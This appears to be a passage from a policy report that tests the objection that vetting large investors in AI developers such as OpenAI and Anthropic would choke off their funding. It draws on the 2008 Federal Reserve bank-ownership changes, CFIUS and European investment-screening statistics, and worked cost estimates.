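The bank rescue and the AI developers' fundraising are close enough in size to compare. US consumer prices have risen by roughly half since 2008, so private investors put about $670 billion in today's money into banks over a year and a half. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about half that sum in eleven months, though their total includes Amazon's conditional $35 billion and some money they had announced before. Anthropic alone raised slightly more in November than the ten US banks had to find after the stress test, even after adjusting for inflation.

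### What the Federal Reserve changed

The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 governs companies that control banks. A company controls a bank if it holds at least 25% of any class of voting shares, if it can elect a majority of the directors, or if the Federal Reserve judges that it has a "controlling influence" over management. For decades, large minority investors had satisfied the Federal Reserve that they lacked control by limiting their holdings and promising not to influence the bank's strategy.

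The Federal Reserve's *Policy Statement on Equity Investments in Banks and Bank Holding Companies* loosened limits on these investors. Some of the old limits were customary, and a law firm's client note on Mondaq lists them as 9.9% of votes and 24.9% of total equity.

| | Earlier practice | From September 22, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Just under 10% | Under 15% |
| Total equity, voting and non-voting | Under 25% | Under one third |
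| Board seats for a holder of 10% to 24.9% of votes | Generally none | One, or two if an approved bank holding company already controls the bank |
| Contact with management | Promises not to try to influence it | Free to argue for changes, but not to threaten to sell shares |

Suppose a bank's equity was worth $3 billion after a share sale. Under the old practice, a single fund could hold a little under $750 million of it. Under the new practice, it could hold a little under $1 billion if enough of the fund's shares were non-voting.

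Many of the old rules remained. A director representing an investor still could not chair the board or any of its committees. Investors could not use contracts to restrict the bank's major decisions, such as hiring executives, raising capital or merging. Business dealings between the investor and the bank had to stay limited.

The Federal Reserve justified the change by its experience with earlier cases. It reasoned that bank boards usually have nine or ten members, so one director would struggle to control a bank without some other source of power. Non-voting shares give their holder no part in choosing management, and the 1956 act sets no explicit limit on them. But the Federal Reserve still thought that a large stake brings influence by itself, because a bank listens to a shareholder whose money it may need again and whose exit would alarm the market. It therefore raised the ceiling on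 total equity but did not remove it.

The crisis does not appear among these reasons, though given the timing it very likely played a part. Lawyers made the connection at once. WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Issues Guidance on Noncontrolling Investments in Banking Organizations* mentions an expectation that the change would bring new capital into banks when they greatly needed it. A regulator that loosens ownership limits in such a week probably believes that they are keeping capital out of banks. This is the best evidence in the episode for the funding objection, though it concerns one particular set of limits.

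### Being examined and being in control

The objection conflates two burdens that American law imposes through different statutes. One, the examination required by the Change in Bank Control Act, ends once the supervisor clears the purchase.

The other burden begins when the Federal Reserve decides that a company controls a bank. The company then becomes a bank holding company and lives under three further obligations for as long as it keeps control:

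- It comes under the Federal Reserve's supervision itself.
- It must be ready to support the bank with more money and management.
- It generally cannot own commercial businesses as well, because Congress wanted to keep banking apart from commerce.

These obligations are much heavier for a private equity fund than a background check. Suppose a fund has put $1 billion into a bank and also owns a supermarket chain. As an ordinary shareholder, it can lose only its $1 billion. If the Federal Reserve finds that the fund controls the bank, the fund must be ready to add money when the bank gets into trouble, and it must give up either the supermarkets or its control of the bank. Private equity funds normally own unrelated companies, and the Federal Reserve noted that many minority investors in banks owned commercial companies.

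Three pieces of evidence bear on which burden kept the funds away. The most direct is the note on Mondaq, which reports that in the lawyers' experience many funds had "shied away" from banks to avoid the second burden, regulation under the 1956 act. The note gives no figures, and the lawyers wanted funds to hire them, but they would know what their clients objected to.

The scope of the Federal Reserve's change points the same way. The press release *Board announces the approval of a policy statement on equity investments* (2008) confined the guidance to control under the 1956 act, so the duty to give notice under the other statute remained. Under that statute, supervisors presume control at 10% of the votes in a listed bank, so a fund that used the new guidance to go from 9.9% to 14.9% would normally have faced an examination it had previously avoided. If examination had been the main deterrent,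 that part of the change would have been worth little to the funds, yet their lawyers presented it as an opportunity.

This inference has two weak points. Before 2008, funds that stopped at 9.9% stayed below both lines, so their choice does not show which one they feared. And a fund could have used the higher ceiling on total equity by buying non-voting shares, keeping its votes under 10% and avoiding examination. A record of which route funds took after September 2008 would help a great deal in testing the inference.

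The third piece of evidence comes from Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis. A year after the stress test, Bernanke (2010) reported in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that private equity investors were still sending the Federal Reserve numerous proposals to buy stakes in regional and community banks, and that it had approved many of them over two years. Some were minority investments, while others brought in new managers as well as capital, so at least some funds wanted influence and accepted official scrutiny to get it. Bernanke didn't say how many proposals failed, and nobody could count the funds that never applied. His account shows that scrutiny did not keep private equity out of banking, but it may have kept out some funds.

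### Did the money follow the rule?

Private money was more plentiful before September 2008 than soon afterwards, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the old limits had been choking off capital.

Private investors were most willing to supply capital early in the crisis, under the stricter practice. According to the BIS, the capital they supplied in that stage covered banks' writedowns on securities. Some banks sold shares to the public, and others made direct deals with private investors or foreign sovereign wealth funds. As losses mounted, these sources became expensive or disappeared, which the BIS attributes to falling share prices and uncertainty about what banks' assets were worth. Banks announced $502 billion of losses in the year to June 2008 and another $436 billion in the following six months. Investors who had bought bank shares in the first year had good reason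 not to buy more later, whatever the ownership rules.

The Treasury announced its program to buy bank shares 22 days after the Federal Reserve's statement and had spent $177.5 billion by New Year. Any effect of the new limits on private buyers in those months therefore cannot be separated from the effect of the government's own purchases.

Private investors put large sums into banks again in the spring of 2009. Bernanke reported a year later that the tested banks had added more than $200 billion in common equity since the stress test results came out on May 7. He credited the publication of detailed results, which let outsiders judge the banks' losses. A speech from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2010), which supervises national banks, also links the reopening of private markets to the end of uncertainty. But bank shares had been recovering since March, before the results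 came out. By September, indices in the United States, Europe and the United Kingdom had regained about a third of what they had lost over the previous 18 months, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Review* (2009).

How banks raised this money also makes the 2008 change an unlikely cause. Bernanke described public share issues and exchanges of preferred shares for common ones, which bring in no new cash. In a public issue, a typical fund might buy 1% of a bank, far below any limit the Federal Reserve had moved, so the change did not affect most of these buyers.

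The Federal Reserve's change may have mattered more for smaller banks. Bernanke pointed out that they have fewer ways to raise capital, and a single fund's investment could easily exceed 10% of a community bank. The private equity proposals he mentioned were for such banks. He gave no total for these proposals in his speech, so one can say only that the new limits may have helped small banks somewhat. The change is consistent with the funding objection, but the $200 billion is poor evidence for it.

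Despite its size, OpenAI still sells large blocks of shares to a few private investors, as the small banks did. Anthropic is now listed, so it could raise money as the large banks did.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Several differences between banks and AI developers affect how much the bank experience can show. Some weaken the objection and some strengthen it.

Banks were selling shares when their prices were falling, while AI developers have so far mostly sold at rising prices. This difference weakens the objection in two ways. Investors who expect a good return have more reason to put up with an examination, and a given sum buys a smaller stake when the price is higher. A bank worth $100 billion that raises $20 billion gives up 16.7% of itself. If its value has halved, it gives up 28.6% to raise the same sum. If the shares carried votes, a single buyer of the whole issue would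 then cross the 25% line and control the bank under the 1956 act.

High valuations keep the stakes that investors buy small. Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI in March for a stake of less than 6%. SoftBank came closer to a threshold in 2025, when it agreed to invest $30 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, equivalent to a 10% stake. If AI valuations fell sharply, developers would be selling larger stakes to fewer willing buyers, as banks were in 2008. A vetting rule would then do the most damage, and the 2008 episode suggests that officials would come under pressure to relax it.

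The investors who considered bank shares in 2008 were mostly financial firms, which could put their money elsewhere if investing in a bank came with too many conditions. Amazon, Google and Nvidia also want to sell computing to the AI developers they invest in. They could lose influence with one of their largest customers if they refused vetting, so vetting should deter them less than it would a private equity fund.

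But an authority might be less willing to approve investors that also have large business dealings with the developer. The Federal Reserve has long held that a major supplier, customer or lender can influence a bank by threatening to end or change the business relationship, especially if it also holds a sizeable stake. It considers how large the relationship is, whether it is on ordinary market terms, whether the bank can deal with others, and whether the bank can leave without penalty. Anthropic's $121 billion contract with Google is enormous by any standard applied to banks. Under a test of control copied from banking, Google might count as a controlling owner even with few votes or none. This makes it more likely that vetting would cover the main investors, which is the second premise, and that some of them would face conditions or refusal, but it is little evidence of whether they would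 walk away.

Banks had deposit insurance and could borrow from the central bank in an emergency, and in 2008 and 2009 the Treasury also bought their shares. Supervisors could therefore keep strict rules for owners without much risk that a bank would fail for lack of an investor. When private money ran short, governments supplied $380 billion. Bernanke recalled that government capital was also available during the stress test in case private investors did not come forward, which must have made bank shares a safer purchase. AI developers have no comparable protection. If vetting drove away one of OpenAI's main backers, OpenAI would have to find another or cut its plans. This strengthens the objection, especially its fourth premise, that developers could not replace lost money.

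The safety net also explains why bank owners carry such heavy duties. The Federal Reserve describes the duty to support a bank as a way of protecting taxpayers from owners who would keep the profits of risky decisions and leave the losses to others. An AI developer has no insured depositors, so legislators have less reason to impose the same duty. They might have another reason, such as the risk that a developer causes damage it cannot pay for. Making large shareholders liable for such damage would probably deter investors much more than vetting them would.

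**Other lines of business.** Copying the separation of banking and commerce would have the most drastic effect. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would fail such a test because of their cloud computing, retail, advertising and office software businesses, and so would Nvidia and the other chip firms. Suppliers accounted for at least $121 billion of the $346 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026, counting Amazon's conditional money. If the ban applied only to controlling owners, a supplier might be able to remain an investor by keeping its stake small and giving up its special rights. But that could fail if large supply contracts counted as a sign of control, as they do for banks. Representative Jayapal's charter framework comes close to such a ban by prohibiting ownership of both AI infrastructure and AI systems.

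The objection would be largely correct about such a rule, because the rule excludes suppliers outright, whatever an examination of them might find. The example rule contains no such ban, and vetting does not require one.

Almost all of the gap that the stress test found was in common equity, the ordinary shares that take losses first, and preferred shares would not fill it. Common shares usually carry votes, so a bank that sold a large block of them to one investor was likely to run into the rules on control. A developer needs cash to pay for computing, and it can use cash from non-voting shares just as well. Anthropic has already sold $26 billion of non-voting shares to its suppliers. Developers should therefore find it easier than banks did to keep investors below a voting threshold, which weakens the objection.

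Bank law is more lenient about information than the example rule, which requires approval when an investor gets access to non-public technical information. In its 2008 statement, the Federal Reserve accepted that a minority investor could send a non-voting observer to board meetings and have limited rights to financial information without controlling the bank. A chip firm that wants to know how a developer's next model will use its hardware might care more about the example rule's information trigger than about votes. The experience of banks does not show whether such a firm would apply for approval, give up the information or decline to invest.

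### What the bank case supports

The third premise combines two claims, and the bank case supports the first much better than the second. Investors seem to hold back from stakes that would bring lasting obligations. Lawyers who advised them reported this, and the Federal Reserve acted as though it agreed. But there is little sign that private equity funds refused to buy bank shares because an official would examine their records and finances. Many applied anyway, although some were buying cheap shares in troubled banks and may have expected high returns to make up for the scrutiny.

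The example rule resembles the notice requirement, because it would not make an investor responsible for the developer's debts or limit the investor's other businesses. Judging by the bank evidence, such a rule would probably deter some investors, but not enough to support the objection. The objection's premise becomes plausible for a charter system that attached continuing duties to every influential owner.

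The evidence on price is even weaker. Bank shares were cheap in 2008 and 2009 for reasons unrelated to who could own them, so the episode cannot show whether buyers demanded a discount for being vetted.

The Federal Reserve could settle part of this question from its own files. If examination did little to deter investors, the number of notices from those taking between 10% and 15% of a bank's votes should have risen after September 2008, when stakes of that size no longer put the buyer at risk of becoming a bank holding company. If notices stayed rare while purchases of non-voting shares grew, the funds were probably avoiding examination as well as holding company status.

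## How an approval requirement raises the cost of capital, and what other regimes show

The bank rescues can't show how large a discount an approval requirement would cause, so an estimate has to start from the burdens on the investor. The investor must wait for a decision, risk a refusal, and disclose who owns it and where its money comes from. Officials may approve the purchase only on conditions, impose duties that last for years, or decide on political grounds.

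Governments that screen investments for national security publish figures on several of these burdens. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign buyers. The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers to notify the government of large purchases in 17 sensitive sectors, including artificial intelligence. Every EU member state now has a national screening law, after Croatia, Cyprus and Greece passed theirs in 2025 (HSF Kramer, *Key Takeaways From The Commission's Sixth Annual Report*, 2026).

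A security review is narrower in scope than a fit-and-proper test would be, but investors face a similar wait and paperwork. The British regime is the closest to ownership vetting because it also covers domestic buyers. According to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), acquirers linked to the UK accounted for 72% of the notifications officials accepted in the year to March 2026.

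### What a six-month review might cost

Suppose an investor agrees to buy $5 billion of a developer's new shares and must wait six months for approval. Its costs might be:

- **Waiting.** The investor keeps the money in safe holdings that earn 4 percentage points a year less than its usual investments: $5B × 4% × ½ year = $100M.
- **Compliance.** Lawyers, forms and audits cost $10M.
- **Refusal.** There is a 5% chance that the authority says no, and the investor then loses 2% of the stake in unwinding its plans: 5% × 2% × $5B = $5M.

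The total is $115 million, or 2.3% of the stake. All of these inputs are illustrative, and some matter much more than others.

| Change to the example | Total cost | Share of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| None | $115M | 2.3% |
| Review takes 2 months | $48M | 1.0% |
| Review takes 12 months | $215M | 4.3% |
| Waiting costs 1% a year | $40M | 0.8% |
| Compliance costs $50M | $155M | 3.1% |
| Chance of refusal is 20% | $130M | 2.6% |
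| Loss after a refusal is 20% | $160M | 3.2% |
| Stake is only $100M | $12.1M | 12.1% |

Most of the cost comes from waiting, so it depends mainly on how long the review takes and what the money could have earned elsewhere. A fund that collects money from its backers only when a purchase closes would not need to set cash aside, and would pay $15 million, or 0.3%. Quadrupling the chance of refusal adds only 0.3 percentage points to the cost, as long as a refused investor can withdraw at little expense.

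Vetting is proportionally most expensive for small stakes because compliance costs don't shrink in line with the investment. The example rule covers any stake that carries a board seat, whatever its size. A fund investing $100 million would surely spend less than $10 million on its application, but even $1 million would bring its total cost to 3.1%. Vetting might therefore discourage small investors from asking for a board seat more than it discourages Amazon.

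If investors passed the full 2.3% on to OpenAI, it would have to sell about 2.15% of itself instead of 2.10% to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, a difference worth about $700 million. Over a five-year investment, the 2.3% comes to less than half a percentage point a year. By comparison, OpenAI's valuation fell by roughly a tenth in about five weeks in the autumn of 2026.

If enough exempt investors will pay full price for the shares, a vetted investor can't pass the cost of vetting on to the developer through a discount, and must either absorb it or drop out. A developer that needs one particular investor, as OpenAI needed Amazon in March, is more likely to bear that cost.

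### How long reviews take

Parties can send CFIUS a short declaration, which it must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a 45-day review, which CFIUS can follow with a 45-day investigation. It can extend the investigation by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. The president has 15 days to decide any case that reaches the White House. According to CFIUS's annual report for 2025, notices cleared in review took 45 days on average. About 55% of notices went on to an investigation, and those took 83 days on average, with a median of 91.

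These counts leave out some of the wait. Deadlines pause when Congress fails to fund the agencies, and three funding lapses between October 2025 and April 2026 paused deadlines in some cases for more than 120 days in total. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) notes that the committee's claim to have cleared 67% of transactions in the first stage excludes the paused days.

Withdrawing and refiling also makes reviews look shorter in the statistics than they are. When the parties and the committee can't reach agreement before the deadline, the parties often withdraw the notice and file it again, which restarts the review period. This happened to 25% of notices in 2025, up from 20% in 2024 and 18% in 2023. An investor that withdrew on day 80 and needed another 80 days would have waited more than five months, but would appear in the statistics as two cases of ordinary length.

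UK officials took an average of 11 working days to accept a mandatory notification, up from 7 a year earlier, according to Clifford Chance. They then typically used 29 of the 30 working days allowed before clearing the purchase or "calling it in" for a full assessment, so the great majority of buyers waited about eight weeks. Called-in purchases that officials cleared without conditions took another 47 calendar days on average, according to figures in Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026). For purchases that ended in a formal order, the median time from filing to order was 122 working days, or more than five months.

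EU timing is harder to summarize because national procedures have different deadlines. Member states also notify the European Commission and each other of some cases. In 2025 the Commission finished with 88% of 667 such cases within 15 calendar days, according to Politis' *Έκθεση Κομισιόν*, a Greek-language news report, but the national decision can take much longer. Jones Day's *Beware Of FDI Screening* (2026) stresses that investors can't complete a covered purchase until the national authority approves it.

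Six months is therefore a long review by these standards, but not an extreme one. Under the example's assumptions, waiting would cost $16 million for a 30-day declaration, about $31 million for a typical British clearance and $50 million for a 91-day American investigation.

Delay also costs the developer money if it needs the funds immediately. Borrowing $5 billion for six months at 9%, the rate on the notes that Anthropic can issue to Broadcom, would cost about $225 million, twice the investor's total cost.

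### How often authorities refuse

| | United States, 2025 | UK, year to March 2026 | EU member states, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 207 notices, 140 declarations | 1,324 notifications | 4,773 |
| Closer examination | 114 investigations | 60 call-ins | 38% of cases formally screened |
| Cleared with conditions | 15 notices | 8 purchases | 9% of decisions |
| Prohibited | 2 | 1 | 1% of decisions |
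| Withdrawn for good | 10 | 4 after a call-in | 3% of decisions |

The EU percentages come from Eversheds Sutherland's *FDI In Europe* (2026) and cover only the formally screened cases that reached an outcome. The proportions barely changed from 2024, although the number of cases rose by 52%.

The risk of failing American review is higher than the roughly 1% implied by two prohibitions in 207 notices, because parties usually withdraw when they can see that they are going to lose. The 207 notices also count some transactions twice. Parties refiled 37 notices during 2025 and another 14 in 2026, so the 207 represent about 170 transactions, 14 of them still undecided at the end of 2025. Of the other 156 or so, the president prohibited two, and the parties abandoned seven because CFIUS could find no acceptable terms or because they rejected the terms it offered. Those nine failures are 5.8% of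 the 156, or 3.6% of the total if the 92 purchases that CFIUS cleared on a declaration are included.

The 5% in the worked example is therefore about right for foreign buyers in the United States. Across the EU, 4% of formally screened cases ended in prohibition or withdrawal. In the UK, one prohibition and four withdrawals amount to about 0.4% of the purchases reviewed, which is probably the better guide for a rule that also examines ordinary domestic investors. Either rate adds little to the cost of capital, as long as refusal comes before the purchase.

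Refusal after a purchase is much more expensive, because a buyer who has to sell a large private stake by a deadline will get a poor price. The table includes a 20% loss for this reason. CFIUS can review completed purchases that nobody reported to it, and HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) notes that this power never expires. In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of possible cases, opened inquiries into 62 and asked for filings in nine. Bank-style ownership vetting requires approval before the purchase, so an honest applicant should rarely face a forced sale. CFIUS also promises not to reopen a transaction it has cleared, except for reasons such as false information or a serious breach of the agreed terms.

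### Disclosure, conditions and continuing duties

Disclosure requirements can delay or prevent investment, and legal fees don't reflect either effect. A fund may have promised its own backers confidentiality, or may hold its stake through a special-purpose vehicle whose backers the developer may not know. Identifying them takes time. An investor that can't or won't identify its beneficial owners won't invest even at a lower price, so for that investor, vetting prevents the investment rather than raising the cost of capital.

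Confidentiality rules can reduce the burden for everyone else. With a few exceptions, US law forbids CFIUS to make public what parties tell it, or even that they have filed. Many investors of the kind that finance AI developers already go through this process. Investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 61 notices between 2023 and 2025, and those from Singapore filed 43. These totals include refilings, and US law makes some filings mandatory, so they don't prove enthusiasm, but they show that investors from both countries have kept buying American companies while subject to CFIUS review.

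Conditions affect different investors very differently. The terms that CFIUS agreed or imposed in 2025 include:

- limits on sharing technical information or intellectual property
- restrictions on communication between the company and the investor
- a government-approved director, board observer or security officer
- independent audits
- government approval before the investor increases its stake or its rights

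Most of these would hardly affect a pension fund, but a chip maker that invested partly to get technical information could lose much of what it paid for.

In its note on the UK figures, the law firm Katten recommends modeling the commercial effect of approval conditions in sectors that often attract them. It also suggests protecting the buyer through a price adjustment, an earnout (a later payment that depends on results) or an indemnity, but gives no typical size for the adjustment. If conditions had a 9% chance of being imposed, as in the EU, and would cut the value of a $5 billion stake by 5%, the expected loss would be $22.5 million. That would raise the total in the worked example from 2.3% to 2.75%.

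Some duties continue for years after approval. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. It ended 23 that year, and at that pace a typical agreement would last about ten years. Companies report periodically, train staff and pay for auditors. Officials made 40 site visits in 2025, about one for every six agreements. If compliance cost an investor $2 million a year, the total over ten years would be $20 million before discounting, less than half a percent of a $5 billion stake.

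An approval requirement could make follow-on purchases more expensive if each one needed a new examination. SoftBank and MGX, which each invested in OpenAI more than once in 2026, would bear the same costs each time. The European Central Bank avoids this by requiring a new approval only when an investor in a bank crosses the next ownership threshold.

### Political discretion

An investor can estimate how often an authority turns down applicants with a clean record, but it is much harder to estimate the chance that officials will refuse approval because of a dispute with the investor's government or with the developer.

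American investment screening gives wide scope for this. Congress lists ten factors for CFIUS to weigh, plus any others that the president or the committee considers appropriate. Presidents made only nine formal decisions on 2,263 notices between 2016 and 2025, though four of those decisions came in the last two years. Presidents also influence which investors get faster reviews. In 2025, on President Trump's instructions, the Treasury launched a pilot program to speed up reviews for investors from "allies and partners".

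This matters more for AI than those nine decisions suggest. After the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, an investor might reasonably worry that an administration would hold up funding for a developer it was in dispute with. The developer may need money most during such a dispute.

Still, the worked example suggests that even strong distrust of officials would add little cost by itself. A 20% chance of refusal raises the total to only 2.6%, because a refused investor keeps its money. Discretion would do more harm by allowing open-ended delay. Bank law limits both problems with published criteria, written reasons, appeals and, in the American case, automatic approval when the FDIC misses its deadline. The funding objection would apply more strongly to a vetting law without these limits.

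### When the price moves during the review

So far the example assumes that the shares are worth the same at the end of the review as at the start, but the value of AI developers' shares has not stayed constant. Anthropic's post-money valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May. The May figure includes $65 billion of new money, so the shares that existed in February rose in value from $380 billion to $900 billion.

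Suppose an investor had fixed the price of a $5 billion purchase in February and received approval in May. It would have paid $5 billion for shares worth

$5B × 900/380 = $11.8B

The $6.8 billion gain is about 60 times the $115 million in the worked example. It would have come at the expense of Anthropic's other owners, because the company would have sold the shares too cheaply.

If the investor can also back out when the price falls, it holds what traders call an option, the right but not the duty to buy at a set price. Traders normally pay for options. A standard approximation for an option to buy at today's price is

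value ≈ 0.4 × σ × √T

as a fraction of the stake, where σ is the annual volatility of the price and T is the length of the option in years. Private shares have no daily price from which to measure volatility, but 60% a year seems plausible for a company whose value can more than double in three months. A six-month option would then be worth 17% of the stake, or about $850 million on $5 billion. At half that volatility it would still be worth over $400 million. Every other burden in this section is small beside it.

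Most contracts would not give the investor the full option. If the investor must buy once the authority approves, the developer loses when the price rises but gains when it falls. However, an approval condition loosens that commitment, because the investor can reject the terms that officials propose or answer their questions slowly. Of the ten transactions that parties abandoned after filing with CFIUS in 2025, three failed for commercial reasons. The CFIUS report does not explain those reasons, and a change in price is one possibility.

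The option raises the developer's cost of capital, as the objection predicts, but it makes waiting more attractive to investors rather than driving them away. It is most expensive for a developer whose value is rising quickly, but such a developer usually has other buyers and can refuse to fix a price months ahead.

Developers and legislators could deal with most of the problem in three ways.

**Repricing clauses** let the two sides fix the sum and leave the price open until approval. Anthropic's shares now trade on the stock market, so an investor could commit $5 billion in January and buy at the market price on the day of approval. OpenAI has no market price and would have to use its next funding round or an outside valuation. Some contracts let the price move only within a band, but a narrow band would not have helped much in 2026. With a limit of 20%, the February investor would have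 paid a price equivalent to a $456 billion valuation and still made $4.9 billion.

Under pre-clearance, an authority can examine an investor before the investor has found anything to buy, and let the approval stand for a year or two. Integrity, source of funds and financial soundness are facts about the investor, so one examination could cover several purchases. Conflicts of interest depend on the developer and would need a separate, shorter check. The Treasury's Known Investor pilot program moves in this direction by collecting detailed information before the investor files. Pre-clearance would suit investors such as GIC and MGX, which have each invested in several AI rounds since 2025.

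A shorter review gives the stake's price less time to move. On the same assumptions, a 30-day limit would cut the value of the option from 17% of the stake to about 7%. A deadline helps only if officials can't easily delay or pause it. British officials pause theirs whenever they formally demand information, and the FDIC's review period starts only once the agency has accepted the notice.

### The investors who never file

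No annual report includes the investors who never applied, or shows that an investor asked for 9.9% instead of 12% to avoid applying.

Filing figures can also make a regime look milder than it is for investors who fall under it. Many European buyers file as a precaution because the rules are unclear and the penalties for failing to file are serious. A&O Shearman's *FDI Screening Reaches EU-wide Coverage As Cooperation Activity Hits Record High* (2026) reports that 35% of cases in 2025 turned out to be outside the rules, even excluding Sweden, whose very broad duty to notify distorts the totals. The firm adds that these filings bring cost and uncertainty about timing. Such filings also inflate the count of harmless cases, which is one reason to prefer percentages of formally screened purchases.

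A count of filings can be misleading because the same transaction may be filed more than once. Chinese investors accounted for 33 notices to CFIUS in 2025, more than any other country's investors, but Japan, the UAE and Canada come first when CFIUS counts each transaction only once. Some of the Chinese total must come from the same buyers filing repeatedly, so it doesn't show that Chinese investors were undeterred by strict screening.

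Total investment is a better guide to whether screening deters investors, although many other things affect it. National authorities in the EU handled 1,444 cases in 2022 and 3,136 in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Fifth Annual Report on the screening of foreign direct investments* (2025). They handled 4,773 in 2025. Foreign purchases of EU companies fell by 15% in 2023, then rose by 2.7% in 2024 and 4% in 2025, while screening was expanding fastest. Foreign investment in new facilities fell in all three years, including by 4.3% in 2025. The Commission attributed the earlier decline to economic uncertainty. Acquisitions did not collapse, but screening could still have reduced them by a few percent.

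The American numbers are no clearer. Total notices and declarations filed with CFIUS fell 21%, from 440 in 2022 to 347 in 2025. But CFIUS warns against reading trends into its annual figures, and the drop could reflect fewer deals.

EU members adopted their screening laws in different years, which allows a more convincing test. A researcher could check whether foreign investors bought smaller stakes, or paid less, in countries that had just begun screening. For AI developers, a researcher could compare the prices paid by investors with a board seat and by passive investors in the same round. If the gap widened after vetting began, that would suggest vetting affected the price. Suppliers that invest complicate this comparison because they may pay more for reasons unrelated to vetting.

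### SoftBank's conditional $10 billion

OpenAI has already raised money that depended on official consent to its becoming a for-profit company. SoftBank could cut its $30 billion share of the March 2025 round by $10 billion if OpenAI did not convert by the end of the year. The other investors' money did not depend on the conversion, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Philadelphia, so a refusal would have cost OpenAI up to $10 billion, a quarter of the round.

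OpenAI could not make the change alone. It was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit business, and because state attorneys general protect charitable assets, those of Delaware and California could have sued to stop the plan. The newsletter Obsolete reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's earliest large investor, could also block it. Elon Musk was challenging it in a lawsuit. SoftBank's bet therefore depended on decisions by two attorneys general, a rival shareholder and a judge.

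OpenAI had first planned to free the business from the nonprofit's control, but it changed the plan after the attorneys general resisted. In May it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. SoftBank endorsed the new plan within about a week rather than treating it as a worse deal and withdrawing, and a SoftBank executive said the company had expected it, according to NBC DFW. SoftBank's board later approved the remaining payment, still on condition that the restructuring went through, Capacity reported.

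On October 28 both attorneys general said they would not oppose the plan. California's, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half and had won concessions on the use of charitable assets, on safety and on OpenAI's staying in California. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, described nearly a year of talks and several changes. Microsoft consented in return for new partnership terms and a 27% stake worth about $135 billion (Fortune, 2025; The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). By the end of December SoftBank had completed its final payment of $22.5 billion, and had sold a $5.8 billion stake in Nvidia to help finance the round (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

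SoftBank's full investment in OpenAI arrived after about nine months, with the terms changed along the way. This is good evidence that a very large investor will accept official delay when it wants the shares, but weaker evidence about the effect of vetting. The attorneys general were examining OpenAI's restructuring plan, so SoftBank did not have to show them its financial records or prove its fitness. SoftBank had also asked for the restructuring, and OpenAI's rising value gave it good reason to wait.

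Microsoft's stake implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October ($135B ÷ 0.27), compared with $300 billion in March. If SoftBank's last $22.5 billion bought shares at the March price, those shares were worth about $37.5 billion when it paid, and OpenAI's other owners gave up about $15 billion because the price had been fixed nine months earlier. The official review was not the only reason for the wait, since SoftBank needed time to find the money anyway.

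Two of the contract terms could carry over to ownership vetting. Investors received notes that would convert into shares after the restructuring, so OpenAI could spend the first $10 billion while the attorneys general deliberated. A vetting law could allow such notes as long as they carried no votes or special rights before approval. SoftBank and OpenAI also agreed in advance what a refusal would cost. An investor and a developer could likewise agree that if the authority rejected a stake with a board seat, the investor would still buy a smaller stake without the seat.

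## Which investors would stay away

The second premise of the funding objection is that much of developers' money comes from investors whom vetting would cover. The third is that those investors would leave, or pay much less, rather than be vetted. Both premises hold for some investors but not others, because a chip maker, a Gulf state fund and a mutual fund hold stakes of different sizes for different reasons.

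### What it costs to reach 10%

At 2026 valuations, hardly anyone could cross the example rule's 10% line with a single purchase.

| Investment | Valuation | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon in OpenAI, $50B pledged | $852B | 5.9% |
| Amazon in OpenAI, first $15B only | $852B | 1.8% |
| Nvidia or SoftBank in OpenAI, $30B each | $852B | 3.5% |
| Emirati funds in OpenAI, up to $10B discussed | $1.25T | 0.8% |
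| Google in Anthropic, $10B in November | $1.1T | 0.9% |

An investor with no existing stake would have needed $85 billion to buy 10% of OpenAI in March and about $125 billion in November. Anthropic's listing price implies a fully diluted value of roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times, which includes shares that notes and employee awards could still create. At that value, 10% would cost about $150 billion.

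Stakes can still grow past the line over several rounds. SoftBank owned 11% of OpenAI in December 2025, as The Business Times' *SoftBank swings to profit on valuation boost from OpenAI bet* reported. If it had stayed out of the March round, the new shares would have diluted its stake to

11% × 730/852 = 9.4%

Instead it bought another 3.5%. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) puts the result at about 13%, for $64.6 billion in all.

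The example rule is based on an investor's share of votes, not capital, which makes its threshold harder to reach at Anthropic. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, leaving 49.9% for ordinary Class A shareholders (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). An investor would need a fifth of all Class A shares to have 10% of the votes. Anthropic has about 13.1 billion shares, of which roughly 5.7 billion are non-voting Class N, which leaves 7.4 billion in Class A. A fifth of those would cost about $123 billion at the listing price of $83. The threshold under US bank law would be lower, at 10% of any one class of voting shares, which here would cost about $61 billion.

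At Anthropic, the example rule would most clearly cover the founders and the independent trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the board. Neither group supplies much of the company's money, so vetting them would put little funding at risk.

### Who holds large stakes now

| Holder | Developer | Share of capital | Votes and special rights | Approval needed to buy more? |
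|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 23% | Rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 | Yes |
| SoftBank | OpenAI | About 13% | Preferred shares, voting terms undisclosed | Yes, if its votes match its capital |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7% | No votes, board seat or observer | Only if information it gets as a supplier counts |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.7% | No votes | Only if information it gets as a supplier counts |
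| Spark Capital | Anthropic | Under 1% | Board seat | Yes |

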